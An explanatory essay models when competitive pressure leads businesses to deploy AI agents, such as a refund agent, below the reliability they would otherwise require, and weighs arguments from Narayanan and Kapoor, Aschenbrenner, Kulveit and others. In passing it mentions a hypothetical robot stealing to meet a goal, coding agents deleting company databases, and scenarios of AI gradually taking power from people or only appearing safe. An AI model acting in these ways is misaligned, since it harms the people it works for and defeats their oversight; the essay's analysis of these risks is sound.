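# Whether competition makes businesses deploy AI before they trust it

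## How a business decides that AI is reliable enough

Competition affects how quickly businesses adopt a new technology, and it may also affect how reliable the technology has to be before they adopt it. For AI, the second effect matters to people outside those businesses because some writers expect customers to make AI companies improve their systems by refusing to buy ones they cannot rely on. That pressure weakens if businesses accept systems they would otherwise reject because they fear falling behind rivals. Whether this happens is disputed, and the disagreement is over what "reliable enough" means to a business.

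Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models and sell access to them. Adopting firms, such as banks, insurers and shops, use those models in their own work or products. Adopting firms mostly use the models unchanged. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams running AI agents, meaning systems in which a language model carries out a task over several steps by using software tools. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, and 14 did no further training. Adopting firms do control where they use a model and what they build around it. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that a developer may measure risk differently from the firm deploying its model, and may not disclose its method.

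### Reliability belongs to a task

An online shop might use an AI agent to issue refunds. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the agent looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to a member of staff. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines reliability as the ability to do what is required without failing, for a set period and "under given conditions". The conditions matter because the same agent might handle lost parcels almost perfectly but handle orders paid partly by gift card badly. A model therefore has no single reliability figure. For the refund agent, reliability (r) is the share of the shop's actual cases that it gets right.

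In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split reliability into consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (holding up when wording or tools change), predictability (confidence that matches actual success) and safety (limited damage when something fails). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, and also reworded instructions and introduced tool faults. Accuracy rose over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. On one of their two benchmarks, which simulates customer service, the newest models broke the rules far less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. The customer service results come from only 26 tasks, so they are a better guide to the kinds of failure a real shop might see than to how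 often those failures would happen.

Rabanser and colleagues also point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone, because a failure has different consequences in each case.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the shop gains v each time the agent handles a case correctly, mostly in staff time. It loses L each time the agent gets one wrong. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) counts legal liability, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation among such losses, and a shop would add the money it paid out by mistake. If the shop does not deploy yet, it gets w per case, the payoff from waiting. Deploying makes sense when the expected payoff is at least as good as waiting:

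r·v − (1 − r)·L ≥ w

Multiplying out gives r·v + r·L − L ≥ w, so r(v + L) ≥ L + w. The lowest reliability at which the shop is willing to deploy is therefore

r* = (L + w) / (v + L)

This is the reliability threshold, or "the bar". In the base case, v = 10, L = 90 and w = 0, in dollars, so r* = 90/100 = 0.90. On 100 refunds at 90% reliability, the 90 correct cases earn $900, the 10 wrong ones lose $900, and the shop breaks even. The shop gains $500 at 95% reliability and loses $500 at 85%.

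Setting w at zero means waiting leaves the shop where it is, with staff handling refunds. If a better system were due in a few months, waiting would be worth more, and at w = 5 the threshold would rise to 0.95. The threshold falls if waiting leaves the shop worse off, and the main candidate for causing that is competition from rivals who have already deployed AI.

The formula simplifies the decision. It treats L as an average, which is a poor guide when one failure in a thousand could ruin the firm; Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for much the same reason. It also assumes that the firm knows r, but often the firm has only a rough idea. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark and relied on trial comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. Reliability can also fall after launch, so that the same confidence score comes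 with a higher risk of error. *Operating Imperfect AI* includes this problem in its cost model. A shop that believes its agent's reliability is 0.92 when it is really 0.85 has misjudged the agent but still requires the same level of reliability.

Whether AI counts as reliable enough can also depend on who inside the firm decides. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. In its illustrative case, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, but the AI costs almost nothing to run, and the employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does. The worker may therefore delegate tasks that the employer would rather leave to people.

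### How the task and the safeguards move the bar

For the same model and the same v, r* can take almost any value, depending on what a mistake costs. If the agent only drafts replies that staff then edit, a mistake might cost $10, and r* is 0.50. If it can close accounts or move large sums, a mistake might cost $990, and r* is 0.99. NIST accordingly sets no threshold itself and leaves the value to human judgment.

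Firms can also lower L for a given task. A reviewer can stop a wrong refund before the money leaves. A $50 limit on what the agent may pay caps the damage from any one error. Store credit that the shop can cancel is easier to recover than a bank transfer. If such measures bring L down from 90 to 40, the bar falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and an agent that was not good enough becomes usable. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly suggests rating each tool an agent can use by reversibility, permissions and financial impact, and keeping human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent grows.

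Many agents appear to have reached production in 2025 this way. Pan and colleagues describe agents that can read systems but not alter them, agents whose changes go through a test environment first, and agents that serve only the firm's own employees. In their survey of deployed systems, 68% ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and towards deployments that worked, so it probably makes general practice look better than it is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a wider sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions by an agent) made through the company's public interface. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and close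 to half were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

Review costs money, though, and this complicates the picture. Suppose a reviewer catches a share d of the agent's errors and costs c per case, and that a caught error costs nothing more. The bar becomes

r* = [(1 − d)L + c + w] / [v + (1 − d)L]

With the base-case values and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors for $2 a case, r* falls to about 0.71. If the same reviewer costs $8 a case, r* is about 0.93, which is higher than with no review, because paying the reviewer uses up most of the money the agent saves.

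*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) reaches a similar result from records of business processes. Stricter rules for handing cases to people raise the share completed safely but add to the human workload, so a firm cannot set reliability and cost separately. But the firm can estimate this tradeoff from logs of past cases before it has an agent. In a test on later cases, predicted accuracy per step was within 3.4 percentage points of the actual figure on average.

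In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an AI system answered difficult financial questions and released an answer without human review only if it scored above a set level. At a level of 0.90, it released 31.71% of answers, and 13.46% of those were wrong. Letting it revise its answers once raised the share released to 62.87% and the error rate to 14.44%. If we apply the refund shop's values, which are not from the experiment, the system loses money at L = 90 with or without revision, and loses more with revision because it releases more answers. At L = 40, it makes about $104 per 100 questions without revision and $175 with it. A firm whose failures cost little therefore has good reason to accept a slightly higher error rate in return for twice the automation, even without competitive pressure.

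### The market check

The idea that buyers keep developers honest, the market check, is a chain with three links:

1. Adopting firms require reliability, and refuse systems that fall below their bar.
2. Developers whose systems fall short lose sales.
3. Developers therefore invest in making their systems reliable.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." It holds that a system has to prove itself in less critical work before any organisation gives it consequential decisions. It concedes that human approval of every action tends either to become a formality or to lose out to a less safe alternative, so it relies on other controls, such as auditing, monitoring and restricted access.

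A developer has provided some evidence for the second link. In the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, Anthropic warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and operating results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. This is weak evidence, because companies selling shares must disclose whatever might go wrong, and safety risks in a prospectus are a much broader category than botched refunds. In another passage, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any leading AI system could damage the whole industry's reputation. This would weaken the link, because a developer that is harmed by its competitors' failures as well as its own gains less from being careful.

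If competition leads businesses to stop refusing unreliable AI systems, developers lose no sales by selling them. Even developers who are responsive to their customers would then be under no pressure from lost sales to make their systems more reliable.

Safeguards also weaken the first link, though less. A shop that has cut L to 40 will buy a system at 0.80 that it would once have refused, so the developer loses that reason to aim for 0.90. Some pressure remains because review costs money. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for testing business agents, compares systems by how much work each must send to people to reach the same reliability target. Even when several products are usable, a buyer who makes that comparison has a reason to prefer the more reliable one, or at least the one that better flags doubtful cases.

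### Four reasons for deploying sooner

There are at least three reasons a firm might deploy AI earlier than expected without lowering its standards, even if it may look from outside as though it has lowered them. Suppose the refund agent is at 0.85, below the base-case bar of 0.90, and the shop has been holding off. Any of the following changes would lead the shop to deploy it.

| What changed | r | v | L | The bar, r* |
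|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improved | 0.85 → 0.92 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Its value became clearer | 0.85 | 10 → 20 | 90 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| Safeguards improved | 0.85 | 10 | 90 → 40 | 0.90 → 0.80 |
| The firm accepts more failures | 0.85 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 → 0.85 |

The number r* falls in three of these cases, so a fall in r* does not by itself show that the shop has lowered its bar. When the shop discovers that each correct refund saves $20, or reduces the loss from each mistake, the amounts change but it weighs gains against losses as before. Only the shop that accepts more failures now tolerates mistakes it used to refuse at the same cost and for the same gain. The charge against competition has content only if "a lower bar" means this kind of change, which in the formula is a fall in w with v and L held fixed.

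Customers may not care whether the shop has learned that the agent is worth more or has lowered its standards, because expected losses from mistakes are $13.50 per case either way. With the better safeguards, expected losses are $6 per case.

The explanations are hard to separate in real data, as Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, show. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Lower standards could explain the difference, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests that they have swapped one safeguard for another. The agent was also improving. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from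 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Some users may also have turned off step-by-step approval, which is the default, only because they disliked it. Anthropic did not isolate these causes, and its data describe individual users rather than firms choosing a policy. Adoption figures alone cannot show that a firm has lowered its standards. A study would also need evidence of what the firm believed about the system's reliability, what it stood to gain and lose, and which safeguards it had in place.

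## The view that businesses will refuse AI they cannot rely on

The fullest defence of this view is "AI as Normal Technology", which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread much as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that take decades to arrive. The effects take that long because someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Benefits and harms both come from use, so they focus more on what organisations let AI do than on how capable the newest model is. They expect people to stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces, with support from regulation.

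### Minor tasks first

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove reliable in minor work before anyone will trust it with something important. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before it was given important work. A shop could likewise let a refund agent draft replies, then pay refunds under $50, then larger ones, and learn at each stage how often the agent goes wrong.

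None of this requires managers to care about safety for its own sake. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms will always be tempted to hand whole jobs to AI, but they expect the risks of understanding and controlling their systems less to hold firms back.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first evidence of caution comes from about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most use decades-old statistics, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor found no transformers, the design behind today's language models. They attribute much of the delay to safety, because it is hard to test a complex model under every condition in which it will be used.

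One example is a tool from Epic, a health software company, that predicts sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect sepsis. The case shows why caution makes sense, but it is also some evidence against the view that businesses will refuse AI they cannot rely on, because hospitals were already using the tool when its real reliability became clear.

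Slow adoption is also weaker evidence that businesses demand reliability than it seems. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay credits regulators, such as the agency that supervises medical devices in the US, with enforcing many of the limits in safety-critical work. Hospitals might be less careful without them. Outside such work, habit explains a lot of the slow adoption. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Not having got round to using AI is different from refusing it. These figures support the forecast of gradual change much better than they support the claim that businesses insist on reliability.

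### Software, where few rules apply

Software engineering is a better test, because regulation hardly restricts AI use there and adoption has been very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that today's AI is so unreliable that teams would risk their own survival if they shipped critical code without fully testing and understanding it. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which AI agents raised the number of lines written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. They argue that releases rose less because people still have to decide what to build and answer for what they deliver.

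That is roughly what one would expect if firms were keeping their standards. The number of releases does not show how carefully anyone checked them, though, and some of the extra code may have had little value. A second dataset in the same essay covers coding sessions that open-source developers volunteered to log. The developers kept only 44% of the code that agents produced in what they finally saved to their projects, and rejected or rewrote the rest. But "vibe-coded" contributions, where the user lets the agent work without reviewing the code, introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. Some developers evidently accept unchecked work, but they are volunteers on open-source projects, and a company with paying customers may be stricter.

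The essay also cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, in which 21% had made large cuts to their workforce in anticipation of AI and only 2% had done so because of AI they had actually put to work. Narayanan and Kapoor use the figures to argue that AI is not yet replacing many workers. The figures also suggest that some executives act on what they expect AI to do instead of waiting for proof that it can. Waiting hurts a shop that has already dismissed its refund staff, so it will accept a less reliable AI agent than it would have before. How many firms are in this position is unclear, because the essay also presents evidence that companies blame AI for cuts they make for financial reasons.

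### The self-driving comparison

For evidence that carelessness loses in the market, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares four companies that developed self-driving cars.

| Company | Approach to safety | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment, voluntary transparency | Leader in safety outcomes |
| Cruise | More aggressive, with worse safety outcomes | Due to shut down that year |
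| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had already sold its self-driving unit |
| Tesla | Aggressive; critics accused it of testing on its customers | Facing lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny |

Narayanan and Kapoor say that safer self-driving car companies had more commercial success, and they believe the link is causal. They argue that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and that poor safety also contributed to Uber's failure.

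Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo had other advantages, including an early start and the backing of Google's parent company. Tesla's outcome was still open when the argument was made, and lasting success with its aggressive approach would count directly against the causal claim.

The Cruise case also depends on a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role in the industry as small but helpful, yet only an authority can take away a licence. Passengers might have stopped using Cruise anyway, but the case doesn't show that they would have.

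Cruise and Waymo also differ from most firms that adopt AI because they both developed their driving systems and ran the services that used them, so a crash was clearly their problem. When a shop builds an agent on another company's model and the agent gives a customer the wrong refund, the shop and the developer can each blame the other. The comparison therefore supports the market check best where failures are public and people can easily tell who caused them.

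### Pressure from society, and pressure from customers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI risk, made a different argument in 2023 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. He argued that anyone who wants to deploy AGI will have to convince others that it is safe. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act as people intend, could therefore be what holds up deployment.

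The argument relies on how people react once they are frightened. In February 2020 most of American society was paying little attention to covid, and a few weeks later the country was in lockdown. Aschenbrenner expected alarming demonstrations of AI to have a similar effect on journalists, employees, company boards and national security officials. The response might be clumsy, but a developer would not get to deploy a system if it could say only that the system would "probably not" go haywire. Even a developer who cares only about winning should then invest in alignment. A solution would be worth a great deal of money even if the chance of facing this obstacle were only 50%.

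Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a manager seeing the agent's errors in the accounts, and it already applies to mistakes such as botched refunds. Aschenbrenner's depends on society blocking a developer, which could happen over dangers that may never have cost a customer money. They also disagree about how hard AI is to control. Narayanan and Kapoor think audits, monitoring and fail-safes can keep it under control, while Aschenbrenner thinks current methods will fail once AI produces work too complex for people to check, such as 100,000 lines of code.

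That last point is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because people cannot object to faults they cannot see. A developer might meet public demand with a system that only looks safe, and everyone might then stop worrying too early. Aschenbrenner answers that people will want a solution that clearly works, so that most can agree it does. It is unclear whether they would insist on one. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action on transparency or auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. Aschenbrenner could reply that the real scares are still to come.

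Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, expects customers and regulators to shape the values of AI systems more than the personal morals of developers do, and thinks this had already happened with GPT-4. Barnett argues that companies that ignore their customers usually lose to companies that listen, and that laws constrain them all. The argument assumes that developers can make AI follow the values they choose. Barnett also concedes that the huge cost of training may leave only a few developers, which would make them harder for competitors to unseat.

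Barnett supports the claim that developers respond to buyers, but does not address whether buyers will insist on reliability. Developers will build a dependable refund agent if shops want one, but they will also build a less dependable one if shops would rather have it cheaper and sooner. So if competition led businesses to accept less reliable AI, Barnett's mechanism implies that developers would supply it.

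### How much survives the exceptions

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the market will give firms an adequate incentive "in many cases" and that regulation should fill the gaps. The largest gap is the race in which companies deploy increasingly powerful AI without enough oversight, and riskier companies drive out safer ones. They call such races extremely common in the history of industry, and they worry more about races to deploy AI than races to develop it.

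They explain past races by costs that firms pushed onto others. Companies did not pay the full price of poor safety, and customers and workers found it hard to judge how safe a product or workplace was. The threshold formula shows how much difference this makes. If the shop bears only a share s of the loss from each mistake, its bar becomes

r* = (sL + w) / (v + sL)

With the base-case values (v = 10, L = 90, w = 0), a shop that bears the whole loss needs 90% reliability to break even. If customers bear half, because they spend hours on the phone or never get their money back, the shop needs only 82%. With the loss split this way and an agent that is right 85% of the time, the shop gains $175 on 100 refunds and its customers lose $675. Their combined loss is $500, the same as in the base case, but the shop now has a reason to deploy the agent.

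Failures that nobody can trace have much the same effect. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of social media, where TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Critics blame those algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still dispute their effects. After a transport accident, by contrast, people can usually identify the product at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. If the shop pays for only one mistake in five because customers never connect the rest to its agent, its bar for using the agent drops to 64%. The shop may not hear about those other mistakes either, so it could go on believing that its agent works well.

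Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Business uses already seem to divide this way. A coding agent that deletes its owner's database hurts the owner immediately. An agent that screens job applications may turn away good candidates for years without the candidates or the employer finding out.

The market check is therefore most convincing for tasks where the firm bears most of the harm from its own mistakes and discovers them quickly. Plenty of office work is like this, but outsiders have relatively little at stake in it. Where the harms fall on others, the argument also needs something, such as courts or regulators, to make the firm pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point, and hold that a race ends once regulation makes firms pay.

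This does not fully deal with a firm that pays for every mistake and still loses more by waiting than by deploying. Raising the share s to 1 does not stop customers from leaving for a faster rival. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that AI's competitive benefits might be great enough to break the usual pattern, but their explanation of races and their remedy both concern costs that firms avoid. They also concede that human approval of every action may lose out to something less safe, which would be a case of competition removing a safeguard. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic review of their essay, suggests that nimble start-ups and firms that ignore the rules could outcompete cautious ones. It concludes that the essay's forecast depends partly on people choosing to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop.

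Businesses' refusal to use unreliable AI also offers no protection against criminals. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can use AI to do harm without going through an organisation's slow adoption process.

### Rapid adoption as a warning sign

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their position would be harder to defend if AI spread through consequential tasks too fast for regulators to act in time. They had seen no example of this, even where no regulation applied, and they called the rate of adoption a key measure to watch.

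In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that headline figures for AI use in risky professions are misleading because most tasks in those professions are mundane. A majority of American doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that people constantly hear they will be left behind if they do not adopt AI, but thought that most of the time people still decided against it.

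By June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were describing the adoption of coding agents as exceptionally rapid, and some of the software that engineers write is certainly consequential. They defend their view by arguing that engineers supervise the agents. If so, rapid adoption alone is not much of a warning sign, and it matters more whether anyone is checking the work. They think stories of badly supervised agents deleting company databases make the news because such behaviour is unusual. They add that the ability to detect a rise in poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work "remains one of the most critical data gaps". News coverage cannot fill that gap, because less dramatic failures, such as a thousand slightly wrong refunds, probably won't be reported.

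In a July 2026 conference talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that many companies "hastily rushed" to automate business processes with agents and are now discovering the limits, costs and legal liabilities. Narayanan did not say how many companies had done so, but put the small gain in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measured at five or ten percentage points. In Narayanan's view, an agent can for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks, and running without people. A refund agent built on a general-purpose model could work alone under a $50 limit, but large refunds would still need a member of staff.

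If Narayanan is right about those companies, they deployed unreliable AI rather than refusing it, and are pulling back after its mistakes harmed them. Developers may still lose business when such firms cancel or reduce their use, but that pressure comes after the first sales and some of the harm, which is later than the idea of a market check implies.

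## The view that fear of rivals lowers the bar

Narayanan and Kapoor treat races as cases where the market check fails and regulation can take its place. Other writers expect races to be the normal case. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies which keep strict human oversight of their AI will be at a significant disadvantage against those willing to give up control, and may become unable to compete. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a company that refuses AI with a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms while its rivals run industrial ones. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which software first advises managers and then does their jobs. Companies that leave decisions to people fall behind, which puts all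 of them under pressure to automate. The story ends the same way whether managers or engineers are replaced first, because competition keeps favouring whatever is faster.

These are arguments about the future, not studies of firms, and they mostly concern AI that does its job well. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions than people, and worry that people will then lose their influence over the economy. A firm that adopts a better tool, such as the industrial loom, has not lowered its bar. The argument applies to unreliable AI only if a firm can have good reason to deploy a system it knows will lose money, which it can when pressure from rivals is strong enough.

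### Waiting can cost more than mistakes

In the base case (v = 10, L = 90 and w = 0), the refund shop needs an agent that is right 90% of the time. Now suppose a rival's agent pays refunds within seconds, and customers who are tired of waiting days for their money start shopping there instead. If this costs the shop $20 in lost business for every refund its staff handle, then w = −20 and

r* = (90 − 20) / (10 + 90) = 0.70

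The AI is no better than before, and a mistake costs just as much. On 100 refunds, an agent that is right 70% of the time would earn the shop $700 and lose it $2,700, for a net loss of $2,000, the same as the cost of waiting. An agent that is right 80% of the time would lose only $1,000, so the manager can be right to deploy it even while knowing exactly how often it makes mistakes.

The change looks larger in terms of failures. The highest failure rate that the shop will tolerate is

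1 − r* = (v − w) / (v + L)

which rises from 10% to 30%. The cost of a mistake appears only in the bottom half of the fraction, so losing $20 a case triples the tolerated failure rate for riskier tasks too. Where a mistake costs $990, the bar moves only from 0.99 to 0.97, but that is still three failures in a hundred instead of one.

The bar depends on the loss the manager expects, which may differ from what the shop would actually lose. A manager who wrongly fears losing $20 a case will also accept 70% accuracy. If the agent is 80% accurate, the manager will deploy it and the shop will lose $1,000 on 100 refunds.

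### From one firm to the next

Once one shop deploys an AI agent, other shops have to worry about it as a rival. In a hypothetical example, five shops could all use the same agent, which is right 85% of the time, and they differ only in how much a mistake costs them. Every shop that waits loses $3 per case for each rival already using the agent.

| Shop | Cost of a mistake | Bar with no rivals using AI | Rivals using AI when it decides | Bar at that point | Result per case after deploying |
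|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | +$1 |
| B | $70 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.84 | −$2 |
| C | $90 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.84 | −$5 |
| D | $110 | 0.92 | 3 | 0.84 | −$8 |
| E | $130 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.84 | −$11 |

Only shop A would have deployed the agent on its merits. Its decision pushes B's bar below 0.85, B's decision does the same to C, and so on until all five use an agent that four of them would otherwise have refused. Economists call this strategic complementarity, which means that one firm's adoption makes adoption more attractive to the others. The example leaves out any profit that early adopters make on customers they win, but they would lose most of that profit once every shop had the agent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar outcome among AI developers, who all invest less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay about the same.

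A single change could stop this chain, though. If a mistake cost C $120 instead of $90, adoption would stop at two shops, because waiting would then cost the others $6 a case, while deploying would cost D $8 and C $9.50.

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, simulated this kind of process with 20 organisations that expected, on average, to lose money on an innovation. Each organisation started from its own estimate of the profit and added a pressure to adopt, which grew with the number and reputation of earlier adopters and with how unclear the innovation's value was. Adoption stopped when a round added too little pressure to persuade the most willing remaining organisation. If the organisations' own estimates were nearly identical, hardly anyone adopted first and no bandwagon formed.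 A moderate spread of estimates produced large bandwagons, but a very wide spread left gaps between estimates that stopped bandwagons early.

In Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's model, adoption also stayed low when the innovation's value was fairly clear. The value of AI agents may be less clear, since most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark for theirs. More surprisingly, bandwagons still formed in the model when organisations could learn that earlier adopters had lost money. But Rosenkopf and Abrahamson built in the pressure to follow, so their results show that such a process is logically consistent, not that real firms behave this way. They also point to economic models of timing in which each adopter's return shrinks as others adopt, which could give those who wait less reason to follow.

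### Copying rivals

Firms may also follow their rivals because they assume the rivals know something they don't. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, give the example of 100 investors considering an emerging market. Twenty are optimistic, 80 are pessimistic, and they do not share their views. If the first few to decide are optimists and invest, some of the pessimists may change their minds, and most of the 100 may follow. They pull out when the investment turns out badly.

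In the learning channel, a rival's adoption suggests that a technology works, whereas in the competition channel it takes business from the firm. The learning channel changes the shop's estimate of r but not r*. A shop that sees three rivals using an agent might raise its estimate from 0.85 to 0.92 and deploy. The shop may be right if the rivals tested the agent carefully, but if two of them were copying the third, it has counted one firm's judgement three times.

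Herding can still let a developer sell an agent that is 85% reliable to a buyer who insists on 90%, so for a while it weakens the market check as much as fear of losing customers does. But the effect of herding should be easier to reverse, because the shop will start to see its own botched refunds. A shop that deployed the agent because it was losing customers would see the same mistakes and keep the agent anyway.

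Managers may also copy others to protect their own reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that this can be rational for managers even when they ignore what they know themselves and the result is inefficient for society. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, explains that able managers each see part of the same truth while poor ones see only noise, so agreeing with others makes a manager look able. Because some of what affects an investment is unpredictable, able managers can all be wrong together, so a manager gets less blame for failing when others fail too. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that, except in degenerate cases, the copying does not depend on able managers seeing the same thing.

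Suppose a mistake at the refund shop hurts the manager's career as much as a $90 loss would if no other shop uses AI, but only as much as a $50 loss if every rival is making the same mistakes. In the second case, the manager's bar falls to 0.83 while the owner's stays at 0.90. A manager who also expects blame for being the last to adopt will set the bar even lower.

The same reasoning can also keep businesses from deploying AI. When most rivals are waiting, a manager who deploys early risks failing alone and will want more than 90%. Concern for reputation makes managers conform, so it lowers the bar only once adoption is normal or boards believe it is.

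### Dropping human review

Kulveit and colleagues' most direct concern is that pressure to operate faster will reduce human oversight. They quote Critch and Russell, who argued in 2023 that institutions will automate partly to gain speed, and that automated companies will prefer to deal with one another because they can complete trades sooner. A company that has a person check each decision would take longer to trade with. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

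A competitor that skips human review can lead the refund shop to skip it too. Suppose the shop's agent gets 85% of cases right, and a reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes for $2 a case. Until a rival offers instant refunds, the shop's best choice is to use the agent with the reviewer. Once a rival starts paying refunds within seconds, every refund that has to wait for a person, whether a reviewer or ordinary staff, costs the shop $10 in lost business.

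| How the shop handles refunds | Result per case before | Result per case after | Mistakes reaching customers, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | $0 | −$10.00 | Not modelled |
| Agent with reviewer | +$3.80 | −$6.20 | 3 |
| Agent alone | −$5.00 | −$5.00 | 15 |

The shop's safeguard pays for itself until a rival makes it slow by comparison. Using the agent alone then goes from the worst option to the best, even though the agent hasn't improved, and five times as many mistakes reach customers.

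Firms also drop human review for good reasons. If the agent were right 97% of the time, review would prevent $2.16 of losses per case, barely more than the $2 it costs. Evidence that firms are dropping human review therefore supports this view only where improvements in the AI don't explain the change.

The decision may be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills for work they think AI will soon do. For the refund shop, that would lower the bar just as dismissing its staff would, even if its rivals did nothing more.

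### Harm that would happen anyway

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains why a firm that cares about outsiders might not hold out any longer than one that doesn't. In its example, someone needs a lawyer and can pay $10,000 for a person or $100 for an AI system. They believe that such systems have bad motives and are gradually taking power away from humanity, and they mind this a great deal. But hiring the AI system saves them $9,900 and adds very little to the problem. If everyone else is going to use the systems anyway, refusing achieves even less.

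When customers bear half the losses from each mistake, a refund shop that ignores their share has a bar of 0.82 instead of 0.90. An owner who counts those losses in full keeps the bar at 0.90, unless the owner decides that customers would be treated just as badly at any other shop. In that case, the owner believes refusing the agent wouldn't spare customers any losses, so the bar drops to 0.82 too.

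Grace's argument is weaker for refunds than for the AI lawyer, because a shop can see which customers it has let down and could have treated them better. The argument is much harder to answer when the harm builds up across a whole economy and no single firm would noticeably reduce it by refusing to use the system. Buyers' caution does little to protect outsiders from such harm, even if every buyer would prefer that nobody used the system.

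### Whether unreliable AI can take customers from anyone

The weakest point in the case is the source of the $20. A rival with the base-case costs and an agent at 75% loses $15 on every refund, so it seems an unlikely threat to a shop that waits. If the rival's AI often fails, waiting might cost the shop little or even win it some customers, in which case w stays near zero and the bar near 0.90.

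People who expect a race reply that only the first adopter needs to gain from the agent without pressure from rivals, and it will tend to be a firm like shop A, whose mistakes cost little. After that, firms can lose money with the agent and still keep it. Shop B loses $2 a case with the agent but would lose $3 without it, so it keeps the agent and goes on taking business from C. Investors can also keep a rival going. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to favour companies that run on AI because those companies can grow without hiring and training people.

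The $20 calculation also assumes that deploying the agent brings back all the business lost to rivals' AI, which may not happen if the shop's agent is worse than theirs. If customers left for refunds that were both fast and correct, a fast agent that is often wrong might bring back only half of them. Deploying would then save the shop $10 a case, and the bar would be 0.80. If the agent brought nobody back, the bar would be 0.90 again.

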